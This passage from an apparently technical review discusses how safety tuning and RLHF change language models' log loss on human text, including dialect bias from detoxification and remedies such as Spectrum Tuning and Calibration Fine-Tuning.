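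Evidence on current models is limited. One literature search found no study that compared otherwise identical models with and without safety tuning on legitimate human text about violence, medicine, sex or hostility. *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (2024) found that developers' tuning makes open models produce less toxic text, and that later tuning by others can change toxicity unpredictably, even with harmless data. That study measured the text models generate, so it doesn't show how well they predict what people write.

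The most relevant measurements are old. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) applied several detoxification methods to GPT-2, including extra training on nontoxic comments and methods that adjusted the model's predictions as it ran. Perplexity rose substantially on toxic tweets, as intended. It rose less on nontoxic tweets in White-aligned English, but disproportionately on nontoxic tweets in African-American English and on tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

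With one of the methods that adjust predictions, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on the White-aligned tweets and 4.3 on those mentioning minorities, or 0.74 and 1.46 nats per token. The tweets in the two dialects were equivalents of each other, so a difference in subject can't explain the dialect result. Xu and colleagues attribute the damage to toxicity labels. Annotators unfamiliar with African-American English often mark it as toxic, and much real abuse mentions minorities, so the methods learn to avoid the dialect and the identity words as well as the abuse. Some of the overall rise may come from training on website comments and testing on tweets.

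Filtering the pretraining data had a similar effect in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021). The unfiltered model had almost the same loss on text about female and male actors, at 3.414 and 3.412, but filtering raised the loss more on the text about women. Among the ethnic groups compared, filtering raised the loss most on text about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best. Neither study tests modern safety tuning, but that tuning also relies on judgments of what is harmful, and those judgments could contain similar errors.

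To separate intended from collateral loss, a researcher would need to run the same post-training recipe twice, once with the safety data and once with the same amount of other data. Before seeing any scores, annotators would sort human texts into harmful material, legitimate material on the same subjects, and ordinary material of similar length and style. A murder scene in a crime novel and a nurse's forum post about overdoses would both belong in the second group. The collateral loss is how much the safety data raises prediction loss on the second group, compared with the other run, minus how much it raises loss on ordinary text. Annotators who speak the dialects in question should check the labels, which could otherwise contain the same error the test is meant to find.

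When the text is a reply to a question, the effect of refusals should be measured separately. If a safety-tuned model gives a refusal a probability of .90 where people always answer, that adds −ln(.10), or 2.3 nats, to the loss on every human answer. If the total rise in loss is 2.5 nats, only 0.2 comes from changes in how the model distributes probability among the answers. A developer might accept the refusals but still want to know about the other 0.2.

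### Remedies that improve predictions of human text

One of the oldest remedies is to keep training on ordinary documents during RLHF, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT in 2022. According to the survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), this substantially reduced the "alignment tax", the loss of performance on standard tasks after tuning.

Adding human text to the training objective could also protect coverage, as the football page example shows. With β = 0.1, tuning reduced the probability of a fan post to about .00005. If the objective also includes 0.1 times the average log probability of human text, and half of that text is fan posts, the optimal probability of a fan post rises to .064. The excess loss on fan posts falls from 9.3 nats to 2.1. Reports still have a probability of .936, so little reward is lost. This calculation assumes that the human text and the reward apply to the same prompt. In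 practice they mostly come from different contexts, where the human text can still preserve predictions but competes less directly with the reward.

Spectrum Tuning changes the training data instead. Sorensen and colleagues train a base model on some of the Spectrum Suite tasks for one pass over the data, with ordinary log loss computed only on the answers. Many different answers are possible at each step, so the model has to learn how people vary and update its predictions as it sees more examples.

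The table shows log loss before and after Spectrum Tuning on tasks from data sources outside the training set. The last two rows are in nats per text, and the others are in nats per answer.

| Task | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey | 1.50 → 1.36 | 1.74 → 1.48 | 1.57 → 1.42 |
| Number Game | 0.705 → 0.639 | 0.697 → 0.621 | 0.864 → 0.618 |
| Political opinions, seven options | 2.50 → 2.47 | 2.62 → 1.97 | 2.58 → 1.99 |
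| Written political opinions | 164 → 164 | 168 → 168 | 167 → 166 |
| Chatbots' replies | 125 → 127 | 124 → 124 | 133 → 134 |

On multiple-choice tasks, loss fell below the base model's in 14 of 15 comparisons and tied in the other. On free text, loss matched the base model's in 28 comparisons, was lower in 4 and was higher in 1. Ordinary tuning had raised Gemma's loss on the World Values Survey to 4.10, so the choice of post-training data makes a large difference.

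Some of the improvement probably comes from learning the answer format. On the political opinions, Qwen and Llama improved only to about the level of uniform guessing. The Number Game results are more impressive because all three models did better than uniform guessing, which none of the base models had. The bigger limitation is that Spectrum Tuning doesn't use chat data, so these results don't show that a fully trained assistant can match its base model.

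Baldelli and colleagues trained models, mostly assistants, to generate random numbers from a requested distribution, a method they call Calibration Fine-Tuning. One version trains the model on the correct probability of each possible next token, and the other on many numbers drawn from the distribution. Perplexity on Paloma stayed the same or improved for 11 of the 12 models with the first version and 10 with the second, though none of the training text was ordinary prose.

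This training may have repaired some earlier damage in the models that improved most. Gemma 3 12B started with a perplexity of 56.6, more than twice that of the smaller Gemma 3 4B, and the first version of the training lowered it to 36.3. Qwen3 14B's perplexity only fell from 9.77 to 9.54. The paper has no scores for the pretrained versions, so we can't tell how close Gemma came to its pretrained perplexity.

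### Remedies that widen what a model generates

On its intended task, Calibration Fine-Tuning reduced the distance between the models' random numbers and the target distributions by a median factor of two to four. This held for kinds of distribution not in the training set. Responses to requests such as "name a random city" also became more varied for most models. With the first version of the training, the average number of first tokens that held 90% of Qwen3 14B's probability rose from 3.5 to 536, and the share of different answers in 100 attempts rose from 11% to 49%.

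More variety wasn't always useful. On a benchmark that rewards answers that are both new and good, 8 of the 12 models improved, but GPT-OSS 20B's score fell from 3.79 to 2.18 with the first version, even though its answers became more distinct. Accuracy on school arithmetic also fell substantially overall. Baldelli and colleagues suspect that training on short answers made the models reason less, so mixing in some longer problems might reduce the drop in accuracy.

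Springer and colleagues try to change how a model writes while keeping what it writes about varied. During pretraining, they put short tags before each passage that give details such as its topic, location and characters. During supervised tuning, they include tags with each answer but train the model only on the answer's words, which largely preserves the range of tags it learned in pretraining. To generate text, the model first samples tags and then writes to fit them.

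Stories from the 2.5-billion-parameter base model had an average entropy of 8.56 across features such as location and genre. Ordinary supervised tuning lowered this to 6.88, while the model with tags scored 8.30, closing about 85% of the gap. The two tuned models were almost equally accurate on reasoning and knowledge tests. Adding tags only during tuning gave much less variety, so the method needs them in the pretraining data, and developers can't use it to repair an existing assistant.

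These results concern variety in the models' own stories, as labelled by another language model. They don't show that the stories have the same range as human fiction, or that the models assign more probability to human stories. Scoring a human story would also be harder than usual, because its probability is a sum over all the tags a model might have drawn first.

Other methods specify a distribution directly. Dierking and colleagues maximise reward while keeping the frequency of each viewpoint close to a chosen target. If the target were a survey's results, the model's answers could match the mix of opinions in the population, though the reward would still favour some wordings over others within each viewpoint. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* instead divides each reward by the probability of the outcome, which makes probabilities proportional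 to rewards. The two condolence openings would then get 53% and 47% without any penalty. But a reward model's scores aren't estimates of how often people write something, so neither method guarantees a good forecast of human text.

### Whether predicting and acting must conflict

Li and colleagues argue that the conflict between acting and predicting text may be fundamental. To write a long, coherent answer, a model needs something like a plan. They found that RLHF models concentrate probability on certain phrases that recur across different answers to the same prompt. These phrases keep an answer coherent and make the rest of it easier for the model to predict. But because probabilities sum to one, documents without those phrases become less likely. Better tuning methods might not avoid this if committing to a plan is part of what makes a model good at acting.

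Given the same prompt, a model can't nearly always give the best reply to an angry post and also assign accurate probabilities to the insults people would write back, because the probabilities of all possible replies must add up to one. But assistants and forecasters usually work in different contexts, and the probabilities for one prompt don't limit those for another. In principle, a model could follow p* after the marker that opens an assistant's turn and keep its base model's predictions on text without that marker. This is difficult in practice because both behaviors use the same weights, and most post-training includes nothing that rewards good predictions on text without the marker.

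The remedies suggest that a model can become an assistant and still predict people well. Spectrum Tuning shows that post-training can preserve or improve predictions of people, and Mistral Small's loss on fiction barely rose when it was made into an assistant. Dierking and colleagues found another sign of this in models that had been trained to favour one side. They trained these models again, only to recognise which answer matched a given view. The models regained much of their ability to adopt the opposing view on request, while their default answers mostly stayed on the trained side.

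Li and colleagues' RLHF models still predicted human text worse than their base models, even after both had extra training on it. RL-Zero kept its variety but was a worse assistant, and Calibration Fine-Tuning made models somewhat worse at arithmetic. These drawbacks could come from particular recipes rather than a necessary trade-off, but no remedy has yet produced a strong general assistant that matches its base model's log loss across genres.

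A direct test would train one model on a full assistant recipe plus human documents from many genres, clearly marked as text to predict, and a second model on the same recipe plus an equal amount of extra chat data. If the first model matched the second as an assistant and matched the base model at predicting new documents, Li and colleagues' trade-off would be avoidable. If a gap remained and didn't shrink with larger models and more human text, their argument would be much harder to dismiss.
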